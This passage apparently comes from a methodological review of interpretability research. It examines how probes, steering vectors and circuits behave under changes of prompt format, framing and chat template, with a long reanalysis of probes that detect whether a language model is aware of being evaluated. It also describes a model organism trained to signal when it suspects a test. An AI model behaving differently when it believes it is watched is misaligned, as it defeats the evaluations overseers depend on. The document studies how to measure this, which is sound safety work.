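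Such a control can change the interpretation of a result. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed only the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and 14.9% of a model's answers changed. They compared this with the effect of paraphrases that altered a similar amount of text and found no evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender. The same comparison did reveal a gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from biographies.

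Researchers can avoid rewriting by keeping the task fixed and changing only a sentence about the context. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 such pairs of prompts. They told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six models, the resulting direction separated real chat messages from prompts in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, although it did worse than chance at several layers. The training pairs share a layout, but the test prompts come from a chat collection and a benchmark, so layout may have contributed to the result. Ruling this out would also require a test set with both kinds of prompt in each layout.

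### What the usual probe detected

Devbunova fitted logistic regressions to the activation at the last token. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24. Results at the other layers were similar.

| Training data | Benchmark questions (evaluation) | MuTual lines (evaluation) | Chat messages (deployment) | Rewritten chat messages (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
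| Two usual cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's labels match the prompt's layout almost perfectly. The probe missed every evaluation prompt written in conversational form and labeled nearly every chat message in benchmark form as an evaluation, so its high accuracy on the original data is no evidence of evaluation awareness.

These percentages don't prove that the probe's direction contains no information about context. If layout strongly affects the score, the threshold could misclassify prompts even if the probe still ranked evaluation above deployment within each layout. Computing the AUROC separately for each layout would show whether that is happening.

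### How far pooled training repairs the probe

Training on all four cells reduced false alarms on rewritten messages from 94.5% to 7.2% and raised detection of the MuTual lines from 0% to 100%. These results don't establish that the probe learned the underlying concept, although Devbunova concludes that it did, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also describes the result as recovering a genuine context signal.

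Devbunova trained the pooled probe on a random 80% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, so the test prompts came from the same four sources, which the probe could have learned to recognise. The centres of four groups of activations will almost never lie in one plane in a 4,096-dimensional space, and whenever they don't, a linear boundary can separate any two of them from the other two. A useful control would be to train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and chat messages in one class and MuTual lines and rewritten messages in the other. If that probe is about as accurate, the original probe's accuracy is little evidence that it detects evaluation.

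The MuTual cell is also a weak stand-in for conversational evaluation. An opening line of dialogue may contain nothing to show that it comes from a benchmark, in which case perfect detection must rely on some other property of the lines, such as style or length.

Devbunova also ran the probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing model safety. Both probes labelled all of them as deployment, which Devbunova takes as a reason not to use such probes as general safety monitors. This test is also the closest the paper comes to testing the pooled probe on evaluation prompts from a new source. The model may process a bare harmful request as ordinary use, in which case the probe's label would match the model's processing even though the prompt came from a safety test.

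A stronger test would put several datasets in each cell and leave out a whole dataset at a time. It would also need more models, since all these results come from one model.

### When a change of format does little harm

Some probes are robust to small format changes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model that show whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They trained on SQuAD, a set of passages and questions, and tested five variations of the prompt template that reworded the instruction and replaced "Passage" and "Question" with labels such as "Excerpt" and "Inquiry". Neither the linear probes nor the sparse autoencoder latents were sensitive to the changes.

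The changes were mild, since every version kept the instruction, passage and question in the same order. Answerable and unanswerable questions also shared one template during training, so the template could not help the probe predict the label.

Changing the dataset was a much harder test. At layer 31, the linear probe reached about 90% accuracy on SQuAD and the best latents about 80%. But the probe did poorly on questions about celebrities' ages, and the latents did poorly on yes/no questions. Every dataset had some latent with over 80% accuracy, but selecting latents on SQuAD often missed it. Probes fitted on different samples of SQuAD had very similar directions but varied widely in accuracy on the other datasets. Passing a template test is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on new datasets.

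Directions for emotions transferred better across datasets. *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) computed them from scenarios written by a language model, then used them to pick which of two texts from other datasets expressed a given emotion. For anger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the transferred direction was right for 89.7% of pairs from everyday dialogues, compared with 89.2% for a direction computed on the dialogues themselves. On tweets the figures were 86% and 86.5%. Each figure comes from the best layer for that dataset. Because the task only compares two texts, it tests ranking but not scalar invariance.

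That comparison used the same prompt throughout. When Maheswaran and Desarkar varied the prompt, they computed new directions for each version. This tests whether the emotions can be detected under each prompt, not whether directions computed with one prompt work with another. The prompt strongly affected accuracy in early layers, while late layers gave high accuracy for most emotions with all three prompts.

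Prompts sometimes mattered in late layers too. In a separate experiment on tweets, they trained new classifiers at each layer of the same Llama model. At the last layer, the classifier's accuracy was 54% with no instruction and 79% with an instruction to identify the emotion, but only 56% with a longer instruction with the same intent.

### Vectors and circuits in several formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports a larger crossed experiment on vectors that steer models. Given a few examples such as "hot → cold" and "big → small", a language model can infer that the task is to give antonyms. A *function vector* is the sum of the outputs of the few attention heads that contribute most to getting such tasks right. Adding it to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model perform the task there. The experiment crossed seven relations,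 including antonyms and plurals, with three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. It used 50 prompts for each combination and tested four Llama and Qwen models.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. To find something more stable, Opiełka and colleagues compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and selected heads whose outputs were similar when the relation was the same, whatever the format. The sum of these heads' outputs, which they call a *concept vector*, still contained some information about format, but much less. At most four of the top 20 heads were the same for both methods.

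In one example, Llama 3.1 70B received a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, it gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. An antonym function vector taken from open-ended English prompts raised this by 56 percentage points, while one taken from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by between 35 and 54 points, whichever format they came from. Although concept vectors were more consistent across formats, function vectors generally had a stronger effect when the formats matched.

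Other experiments test whether a whole *circuit* carries over. A circuit is a set of components and connections that reproduces a model's behaviour on a task when the researcher replaces everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) used 32 variants of four tasks, which differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. None of those seven pairs involved arithmetic or sequence completion.

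Rai and colleagues also found that pooling can hide such differences. They searched for a single circuit on a mix of addition problems and a task about which box holds which object. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, this pooled circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Nearly all of the pooled circuit's connections were also in at least one of the circuits found on each task separately. Devbunova's pooled probe could likewise combine two format-specific signals without having found a common one.

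In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that GPT-2 small's circuits for making a verb agree with its subject fell into two groups by template, with almost no connections in common. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible because the number of possible templates is unlimited. By contrast, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that could control the verb across templates. The circuit accounted for 83% of the behaviour on one template and 81–88% under most changes to that template, but adding an adverb before the verb was an exception.

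Wu and colleagues measured how many connections the circuits shared, while the other paper measured whether a circuit still worked. Rai and colleagues' results suggest that overlap is only a rough guide to function, since the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that worked in both. Testing the old circuit on the new format is more informative.

Which format changes matter also depends on the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences where the model must name the person who receives something. GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, and Pythia's on smaller changes of wording. Researchers therefore can't assume that a change that is harmless in one model will be harmless in another.

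Sometimes a format changes the model's ability as well as its internal activity. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits but 36.4% with English words. Models almost always failed on sums in words that barely engaged the circuit they used for digits. If a probe's score falls after a format change, the researcher should check whether the model still gives the right answers before attributing the drop to the probe.

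Conversely, the answer can change while the internal judgement stays much the same. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) found that rating and yes/no prompts shared components in the middle and late layers but used separate, later components to produce the answer.

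To test whether the shared components carried the judgement, Feldhus and colleagues copied those components' activations from a prompt with a top rating into one that normally gets a negative answer. This reversed over 99% of the answers on most tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, but never more than 25% in Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the failures mainly to the answer-producing components, but acknowledge that the copied activations might themselves be specific to the rating format. Rewording the instructions changed the circuits little, but renaming the prompt's field labels changed them noticeably. Similar renaming did not harm the answerability probes.

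### Does the architecture guarantee a shared direction?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers must encode certain features in the same subspace in every context. Their reason is that parts of a transformer read the residual stream through fixed matrices. One such matrix converts the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Let W be a matrix of this kind and f a feature, such as whether the text refers to France. The theorem applies if some fixed vector φ satisfies

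φᵀW h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

where h(c) is the activation and g assigns a number to each value of the feature. If w = Wᵀφ, two contexts with the same feature value must have the same w · h, so their activations can differ only at right angles to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about the feature lies in one subspace that doesn't depend on context.

The proof depends almost entirely on the condition that a single readout w gives the same number in every context with the same feature value. In the factor model, this means equal intercepts and gaps in every format and no noise, which is an extreme case of strict invariance. If the contexts include both chats and benchmark questions, the theorem assumes what a cross-format test is meant to check. If the model uses one readout for chats and another for benchmark questions, the condition fails and the theorem doesn't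 apply.

Saurez and colleagues also note that their argument may not cover how attention heads select the tokens they attend to. A new layout can easily change that selection.

Their experiments mostly varied the wording. They used the activation for a name such as "France" to classify descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". With the best attention head in Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 83% for five countries and 52% for six emotions. Both are well above chance, so names and descriptions share some directions.

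A weaker version of the argument is plausible. A model applies the same weights to every format, so reusing one direction is simpler than learning a separate one for each, which may be why the emotion directions transferred so well. But Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, even though the vectors came from heads that strongly affected the models' answers.

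## Measuring how far a result depends on prompt wording

A crossed design works well for layouts because a study can include the few that matter, but there are too many possible wordings to include them all. For example, a researcher can tell a model that it is being tested by mentioning a benchmark, a safety audit or a panel of graders, and can phrase each of these in many reasonable ways. A study that uses only one wording can't show whether the result depends on it. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, gives a way to estimate how much each such choice matters and how many wordings a study needs.

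### Dividing up the variance

A measured score is usually one of many that would have served equally well. The teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the example of an investigator who measures writing ability using some essay topics and raters, but would have accepted others. The theory calls topics and raters *facets* of the measurement. The writers are not a facet, because the investigator wants to tell them apart.

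If every rater marks every writer's essay on every topic, the variance of the marks divides into seven parts. Brennan's hypothetical figures are for one essay marked by one rater.

| Source of variance | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 0.25 | some people write better, averaged over all topics and raters |
| Topics | 0.06 | some topics are harder for everyone |
| Raters | 0.02 | some raters are stricter with everyone |
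| Writers × topics | 0.15 | different people do well on different topics |
| Writers × raters | 0.04 | raters disagree about who writes better |
| Topics × raters | 0.00 | raters are stricter on some topics |
| Remainder | 0.12 | the three-way interaction and all other error |

A hard topic lowers everyone's mark without changing the ranking, but the variance components that involve an interaction with the writers do change it. The *generalizability coefficient* is the writers' variance divided by the sum of that variance and those components. With one essay and one rater, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.12), or about 0.45.

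Averaging over more conditions shrinks the error, but how much depends heavily on which conditions are added. With six marks per person, having one rater mark six essays gives a coefficient of 0.75, compared with 0.59 for six raters marking one essay. Adding essays helps more because the interaction with topics was nearly four times as large as the interaction with raters.

When a study compares language models, the models take the place of the writers, and the framing and the test items are facets. Suppose model A scores 0.75 and model B 0.65 under one framing, and the scores swap under another. Testing on more items makes all four scores more precise, but the ranking still depends on the framing.

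### How many framings and how many items

For this kind of comparison, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, writes the coefficient as

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²mw/k + σ²mi/n + σ²res/kn)

Here k is the number of framings and n is the number of blocks of test items. The variance σ²m measures the real differences between models, averaged over all acceptable framings and items. The next two terms are the model-framing interaction (w stands for "wrapper", meaning framing) and the model-item interaction, and σ²res is the remaining variance.

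The table shows this calculation for invented components of 1, 9, 1 and 1, which make the interaction with framing nine times as large as the real difference between models.

| Framings (k) | Item blocks (n) | Denominator | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 9 + 1 + 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 + 9 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 + 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.0125 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 100 | 1 + 0.45 + 0.01 + 0.0005 | 0.68 |

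Testing a hundred times as many items under one framing barely raises the coefficient, while spreading 80 scores per model over 20 framings raises it a lot. The number of items still matters. With four blocks, the coefficient approaches 0.80, a conventional target, but never reaches it however many framings the researcher adds, because the interaction with items remains. With unlimited items, 36 framings would be enough to reach 0.80.

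The coefficient applies to rankings, so a framing that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect it. That shift would still mislead someone who compared a score with a cut-off or with a figure from another paper. A stricter coefficient, Φ, suits those comparisons because its denominator also includes the variance of the framings, the items and their interaction. Similarly, adding a constant to all of a probe's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but can change its error rates at a fixed threshold.

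### Which wordings count as equivalent

Estimates of how far a result depends on prompt wording are themselves heavily affected by which wordings the researcher treats as interchangeable. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, Kishore (2026) treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. The error estimate will be too high if the wordings differ in substance and too low if they are nearly identical. Kishore advises fixing the criteria first, then varying only features that should be irrelevant to them, and having two experts confirm that the versions are equivalent.

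The tutorial's simulated data also show why rerunning the same prompt is a poor check. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model had a reliability of about 0.93, but the generalizability coefficient for a single run was only 0.74 once other prompts and models counted as acceptable alternatives.

A high coefficient doesn't show that the scores are valid, because an error shared by every condition looks the same as a real difference between the things being measured. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all the simulated model raters, and the coefficient for four prompts and three models was still 0.93.

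Prompt wording is not always a large source of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, split the variance of a safety benchmark's average score by source. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, while the choice of model to judge the answers contributed 43.8%. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, all terms involving the prompt together contributed 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt.

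Personality questionnaires gave nearly the opposite result. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models five personas to play and varied four other parts of the prompt without changing its meaning. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option labels (for example, from 1–5 to A–E) affected the answers more than paraphrasing the question did. For a substantial share of questions, the four kinds of change together explained more of the variation in answers than the persona did. The size of the wording facet therefore has to be estimated in a pilot study on the task at hand.

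### One score under 36 framing pairs

Noël estimated dependence on prompt wording for evaluation-awareness probes, where two studies had used much the same method and reached conflicting conclusions. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They wrote questions, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, with "Yes" and "No" as options, and subtracted the mean activation on one answer from the mean on the other. They then tested the resulting direction on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset labelled as testing or deployment. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it reached an AUROC of 0.816 at the best layer. Directions from six different training sets ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, an early sign that the choice of contrast mattered.

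Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the score rises with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested several sizes of model from each family, 11 models in total. In Gemma 2 the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest, and in Qwen2.5 it showed no steady trend with size.

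To test the effect of wording, Noël wrote six evaluation texts, which announce an evaluation, and six deployment texts, which describe ordinary use, then paired each evaluation text with each deployment text to make 36 pairs. One evaluation text describes a trial that an oversight team is watching live. Among the deployment texts, one describes an agent midway through a job, another a production system answering one request among many, and a third a private chat that nobody records or grades. The task inside the framing was byte-for-byte identical. For each pair, Noël computed the direction as the difference between the mean activations under the two framings.

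The main experiment used the 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and the same 400 test prompts as the earlier studies. The score is how far the AUROC at the best layer is from 0.5, so a score of 0.2 means an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. The table shows the results for the oversight text paired with each of the three deployment texts.

| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
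|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Production system | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first pair would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while one who used only the third would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

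Correlations over four points are fragile; in the last row, a single high score from the smallest model produces the whole negative trend. Noël therefore split the test prompts into random halves and computed each pair's slope separately in each half. The slopes correlated at 0.78 between halves, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.87 for the full set of prompts. Each pair's slope is thus mostly reproducible for these four models, but the check doesn't show that a fifth Qwen2.5 model would lie on the same line.

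The directions also depended on the framing. Across ten models from four families, two directions from the same framing pair but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different pairs averaged only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Each direction is a difference in means, so this gap does not come from the noise correction that can rotate a trained probe. A cosine of 0.37 is still far higher than unrelated directions would give in a space with this many dimensions. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in direction to a part common to all pairs, 40% to the evaluation text and 32% to the deployment text.

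The additive model of a crossed design would predict that pattern. Using the same task in both framings removes any difference between tasks, but the framings still differ in many ways besides evaluation. The agent text mentions a waiting user and an unfinished job, and the difference in means includes the effects of both.

### The model's share of the variance

In the Qwen2.5 experiment, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The generalizability coefficient (Eρ²) was 0.018 for one framing pair and one block of items. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings with the original number of items would raise it to 0.54.

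The worked example set the real difference between models at 1 and used an invented value of 9 for the interaction with framing. On that scale, the interaction calculated from these figures is about 47. By the formula, reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would then take roughly 190 framings, even with unlimited items.

Noël also gives a much lower number, about nine framings, which holds if the true differences between models are as large as the spread of the published scores, 0.102 from the lowest to the highest of the four models. Nine is better read as a minimum, because the published spread comes from a single set of contrastive prompts and so probably includes a good deal of the interaction that the extra framings are meant to average out. When Noël averaged each model's score over all the framings, the spread shrank to 0.023.

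Anyone who repeats the exercise should analyse the two halves of the pair as separate facets. The 36 pairs come from 12 texts, so they are not 36 independent samples of wording. Treating them as independent would have given a coefficient of 0.63 for the whole experiment, whereas the correct analysis gives 0.26.

Noël also ran 12 versions of the pipeline that differed in details papers seldom report, such as the layers considered, the handling of whitespace tokens and the line endings in the prompt file. All 12 were consistent with the published description. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the total variance, more than any other component. At one point, changing the line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

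### Directions without content

A score of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless direction would score. Comparing it with such a direction adapts the random-label test from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A linear probe in that paper was 97.2% accurate on words' real parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on random labels. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real parts of speech but 92.8% accurate on the random labels.

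The evaluation-awareness directions come from a separate set of questions, so randomising the test labels would miss the point. Noël randomised the construction of the direction. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i, and N is the number of questions, the original direction is the average of aᵢ − bᵢ. The *label-permuted control* is

d = (1/N) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The questions, the token position and the choice of the best layer all stay the same. Only the consistent labelling, which gave the direction its meaning, is gone. Repeating this 200 times gives a distribution of scores to compare with the real one.

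For the four Qwen2.5 models, the average control score was between 70% and 116% of Manek's published score. The 7B model's published score of 0.190 was below the control average.

The control scores are this high because choosing the best of 24 to 36 layers and counting an AUROC of 0.3 as equal to 0.7 both turn chance fluctuations into positive scores. Nguyen and colleagues had also tested random directions and reported an AUROC of only 0.517, but they used a single fixed layer, so choosing the best layer couldn't raise their score.

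The other cause is that the two kinds of test prompt differ enormously. Let δ be the difference between their average activations and Σ the covariance within each kind. For a random direction, the expected squared ratio of gap to noise is about

|δ|² / tr(Σ)

where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. If the two kinds of prompt differed along only one direction, a random direction would pick up almost none of the difference, and the ratio would be around one divided by the number of dimensions. Noël measured values 100 to 1,000 times larger. The formula then predicts an average AUROC of 0.57 at a single layer for an arbitrary direction, and the observed average was 0.60.

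The two sets of prompts also differ clearly in their text. The "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts are requests from real users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, relying on words such as "choice" and "would" for one set and "write" and "message" for the other. This shows that a direction can score well by reflecting format alone, the same weakness that Devbunova found in probes trained on benchmark questions. It doesn't show that the classifier is a better detector than the probes, because only the classifier was trained on labels from this dataset.

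Llama 3.2 1B, which had the highest AUROC in Manek's study (0.873), also fits this explanation. When Manek asked the model directly whether each prompt was a test, 50.8% of its usable answers were correct.

The control scores also depend on the prompt format, which was not reported. Manek's released code includes two formats, one with a system message and one with only a user message, and doesn't record which produced the published scores. For the 0.5B model, the published score of 0.211 is 2.1 standard deviations above the control average under one format and 0.2 under the other. One of the four models exceeds its control by two standard deviations only with the system format, and two others do so only with the user format.

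### What the reanalysis leaves of the two studies

The main claim of Chaudhary and colleagues still held after the one correction Noël could apply. Choosing the best layer inflates every score. This inflation typically makes up about 30% of the published value but hardly grows with model size, so subtracting it lowers the correlation between score and size only from 0.60 to 0.56.

This is a limited test. The label-permuted control would have required running all 15 models, up to 70 billion parameters, which Noël didn't do, and no one has tried the 36 framing pairs on them. The score from this set of questions seems to rise with size in these models, but another set might give a different trend.

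Chaudhary and colleagues also left the Qwen family out of their main analysis, partly because its scores did not rise with size and partly because of reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Noël found that the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones under exactly half of the framing pairs. Framing could therefore keep scores from rising with size even without contamination, although this doesn't rule contamination out.

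Manek's main claim held up less well. It concerned the layer with the highest AUROC, which was near the end of the network in smaller models (97% of the way through Qwen2.5 3B) and near the start in some larger ones (3% in the 32B). AUROC is almost flat across many layers, so small changes in the data can move the peak a long way. When Noël resampled the items, the peak's position typically varied across 26% of the layers, and in one case across 83%. The peak may really shift with model size, but this measurement is too imprecise to show it.

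Noël concludes that framing explains why the two studies disagree about the direction of the trend, because both published correlations fall between −0.99 and +0.94. This is weak evidence, since nearly any correlation would fall in that range. The studies also tested different models, which could explain the disagreement. The experiment does show that framing alone can reverse the trend in one model family, so neither study's trend can be attributed to the models without testing other wordings.

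### How far the conclusion extends

The figure of 0.8% comes from four models. *Generalizability Theory*, a review by Shavelson and Webb (1981), calls the instability of estimated variance components the field's "Achilles heel". The estimate for the things being measured, here the models, is usually the least stable. To obtain it, a researcher takes the variance of the models' average scores and subtracts the part that interactions and noise would produce. Errors in all the other components therefore carry over, and the result can be negative.

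Noël repeated the experiment on two more model families. The coefficients in the table are again for one framing pair and one block of items. They are computed the same way for all three families, which gives a slightly lower value for Qwen2.5 than the main analysis.

| Family | Sizes tested | Range of correlations | Pairs with a positive correlation | Variance due to model | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
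| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.99 to +0.94 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.62 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.84 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

In every family, some framing reverses the trend, and the coefficient is far below 0.80. But the magnitudes differ widely, and in OLMo-2 the score rises with size in five-sixths of the framing pairs. Ten framings would be enough to reach a coefficient of 0.80 for OLMo-2, based on the measured components and without the charitable assumption. The qualitative finding is much better supported than the 0.8% figure.

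Noël also chose varied framings. The evaluation texts cover benchmarks, leaderboards, certification, grading against a rubric, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and live oversight. By Kishore's standard, some of these may be different instruments, since a model could reasonably process a leaderboard run and a safety audit as different situations. Part of the interaction would then reflect the vagueness of the concept rather than the wording. Testing several paraphrases of each text would separate the two. The distinction matters less for the published comparisons, because they report scores for "evaluation awareness" in general and the method doesn't determine which kind of evaluation the prompts should describe.

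Finally, the results concern a way of computing a score, and models may well recognise tests even if this score doesn't reliably measure it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation. It did so on 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Telling the model that the interaction was an evaluation raised this to 94%, and telling it the interaction was not an evaluation lowered it to zero, so the model clearly responded to information about being tested.

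Directions from contrasting prompts were, however, poor at predicting when the symbol would appear. Four of them had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four datasets. Yet adding one of the four to the activations raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, so a direction that failed to predict the symbol could still affect how often it appeared. Donnelly and colleagues built the directions on the model before its special training, which may have made them worse predictors. The symbol is also an imperfect label, because it appeared mostly in response to cues typical of exam questions and seldom in response to suspicious requests.

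## Testing with and without the chat template

Unlike rewording, a chat template changes a prompt's basic structure by adding tokens that the user didn't write and that the model learns to use during post-training.

In the models discussed here, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The template tokens before the user's message, such as the role name "user", can therefore change the activations of every word in it. The template tokens after the message can't affect those activations, but they can collect information about the whole request just before the model starts its reply.

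Minder and colleagues cite several studies in which template tokens collected information in this way. One of them, a 2025 paper by Leong and colleagues, found that the refusals of safety-trained models rely on information gathered in the template region.

### Four cells instead of two

If a truth probe's scores change between a base model reading plain text and a chat model reading templated text, either the model or the template could be responsible. Separating their effects requires a crossed design that tests each model with each format.

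Let S be any quantity that matters for invariance, such as the average score of false statements. The four cells give three effects:

post-training effect on plain text = S(chat, plain) − S(base, plain)

template effect in the base model = S(base, templated) − S(base, plain)

interaction = S(chat, templated) − S(chat, plain) − S(base, templated) + S(base, plain)

The interaction is the extra effect of the template in the chat model compared with the base model. It captures how post-training changed the model's response to the template, which the usual two-cell comparison can't isolate. The table shows invented results for a frozen truth probe.

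| Model and format | Average score of false statements | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain | 0 | 2.0 |
| Chat, plain | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Base, templated | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Chat, templated | 3.0 | 1.2 |

A researcher with only the first and last rows would see false statements rise by 3 points and might conclude that post-training had changed how the model represents truth. With all four rows, the researcher can attribute 0.5 points of the rise to post-training on plain text, 1.0 to the template in the base model, and the other 1.5 to the interaction between the two. A threshold of 1, halfway between the classes in the first row, would still work fairly well for the chat model on plain text, but most false statements in templated chats would exceed it.

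The probe should also read the same token in all four cells. Plain and templated prompts end differently, so reading the last token of each prompt would introduce a third variable. The last token of the user's text appears in all four cells, and reading there shows the effect of the template tokens that come before the message. A separate comparison within the templated cells can then show what changes between that token and the end of the prompt.

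Du and colleagues found that a truth probe transfers between Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, but they tested it only on plain text without a chat template, so we can't tell from this how the probe would do inside one.

### When the base model hardly knows the template

This design is weakest when the base model is given templated text. A template token may have been reserved in the vocabulary but hardly used in pretraining, so its *embedding*, the vector the model starts from for that token, may be close to arbitrary. Other developers include templated conversations in pretraining, and their base models may handle template tokens well. Two base models can therefore give quite different results on templated text for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested.

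Minder and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended their comparison of base and chat models from Gemma to Llama. Some of Llama's template tokens had very different embeddings in the two models, which was not true of Gemma's. The team replaced one template token with two line breaks and two others with four hash signs. This keeps the conversation's layout and uses tokens that both models were trained on, but the chat model no longer receives the exact format used in its post-training.

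Gemma's template also causes problems, since the official version often breaks the base model. *Model diffing*, the study of how fine-tuning changes a model internally, often depends on running the base model with the chat template. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) looked for latents of a base-model sparse autoencoder that were more active in Gemma's chat version, but couldn't interpret the ones they found. They list interference from template tokens, the small capacity of their autoencoder and the large difference between the models as possible reasons.

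An unreliable score in this cell distorts two of the three effects. If unfamiliar tokens raise the base model's templated score by 1, the template effect comes out 1 too high and the interaction 1 too low. In the invented example, the base model's whole template effect could be such an artefact, in which case the interaction would be 2.5, not 1.5. The other cells can still be used to compare the base and chat models on plain text, and to compare plain and templated text within the chat model.

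Before relying on the base model's results with the chat template, a researcher can test whether the model predicts ordinary text much worse after the template tokens than after a plain line break. The researcher can also add a third format that marks the speakers with ordinary words, such as "User:" and "Assistant:". If the base model's scores are similar with plain text and these labels but jump with the official template, the special tokens are the likely cause. If the scores already change with the labels, the conversational layout matters too.

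### Using chat activations only at the template tokens

Minder and colleagues tested how much of a chat model's behaviour depends on its activations at template tokens. They ran the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B on the same 512 templated conversations, in which the chat model had written the replies. At layer 13 of 26, they combined the two models' activations, using the chat model's at template tokens and the base model's at all other tokens. They then ran the combined activations through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the next-token predictions with the unmodified chat model's.

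Their measure was the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ p_hybrid(t) × log( p_hybrid(t) / p_chat(t) )

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. It is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. For the no-patch baseline, Minder and colleagues used base activations at every token.

| Activations at layer 13 | KL, full reply | KL, first nine tokens |
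|---|---|---|
| Base at every token (no patch) | 0.482 | 1.69 |
| Chat at template tokens, base elsewhere | 0.239 | 0.507 |
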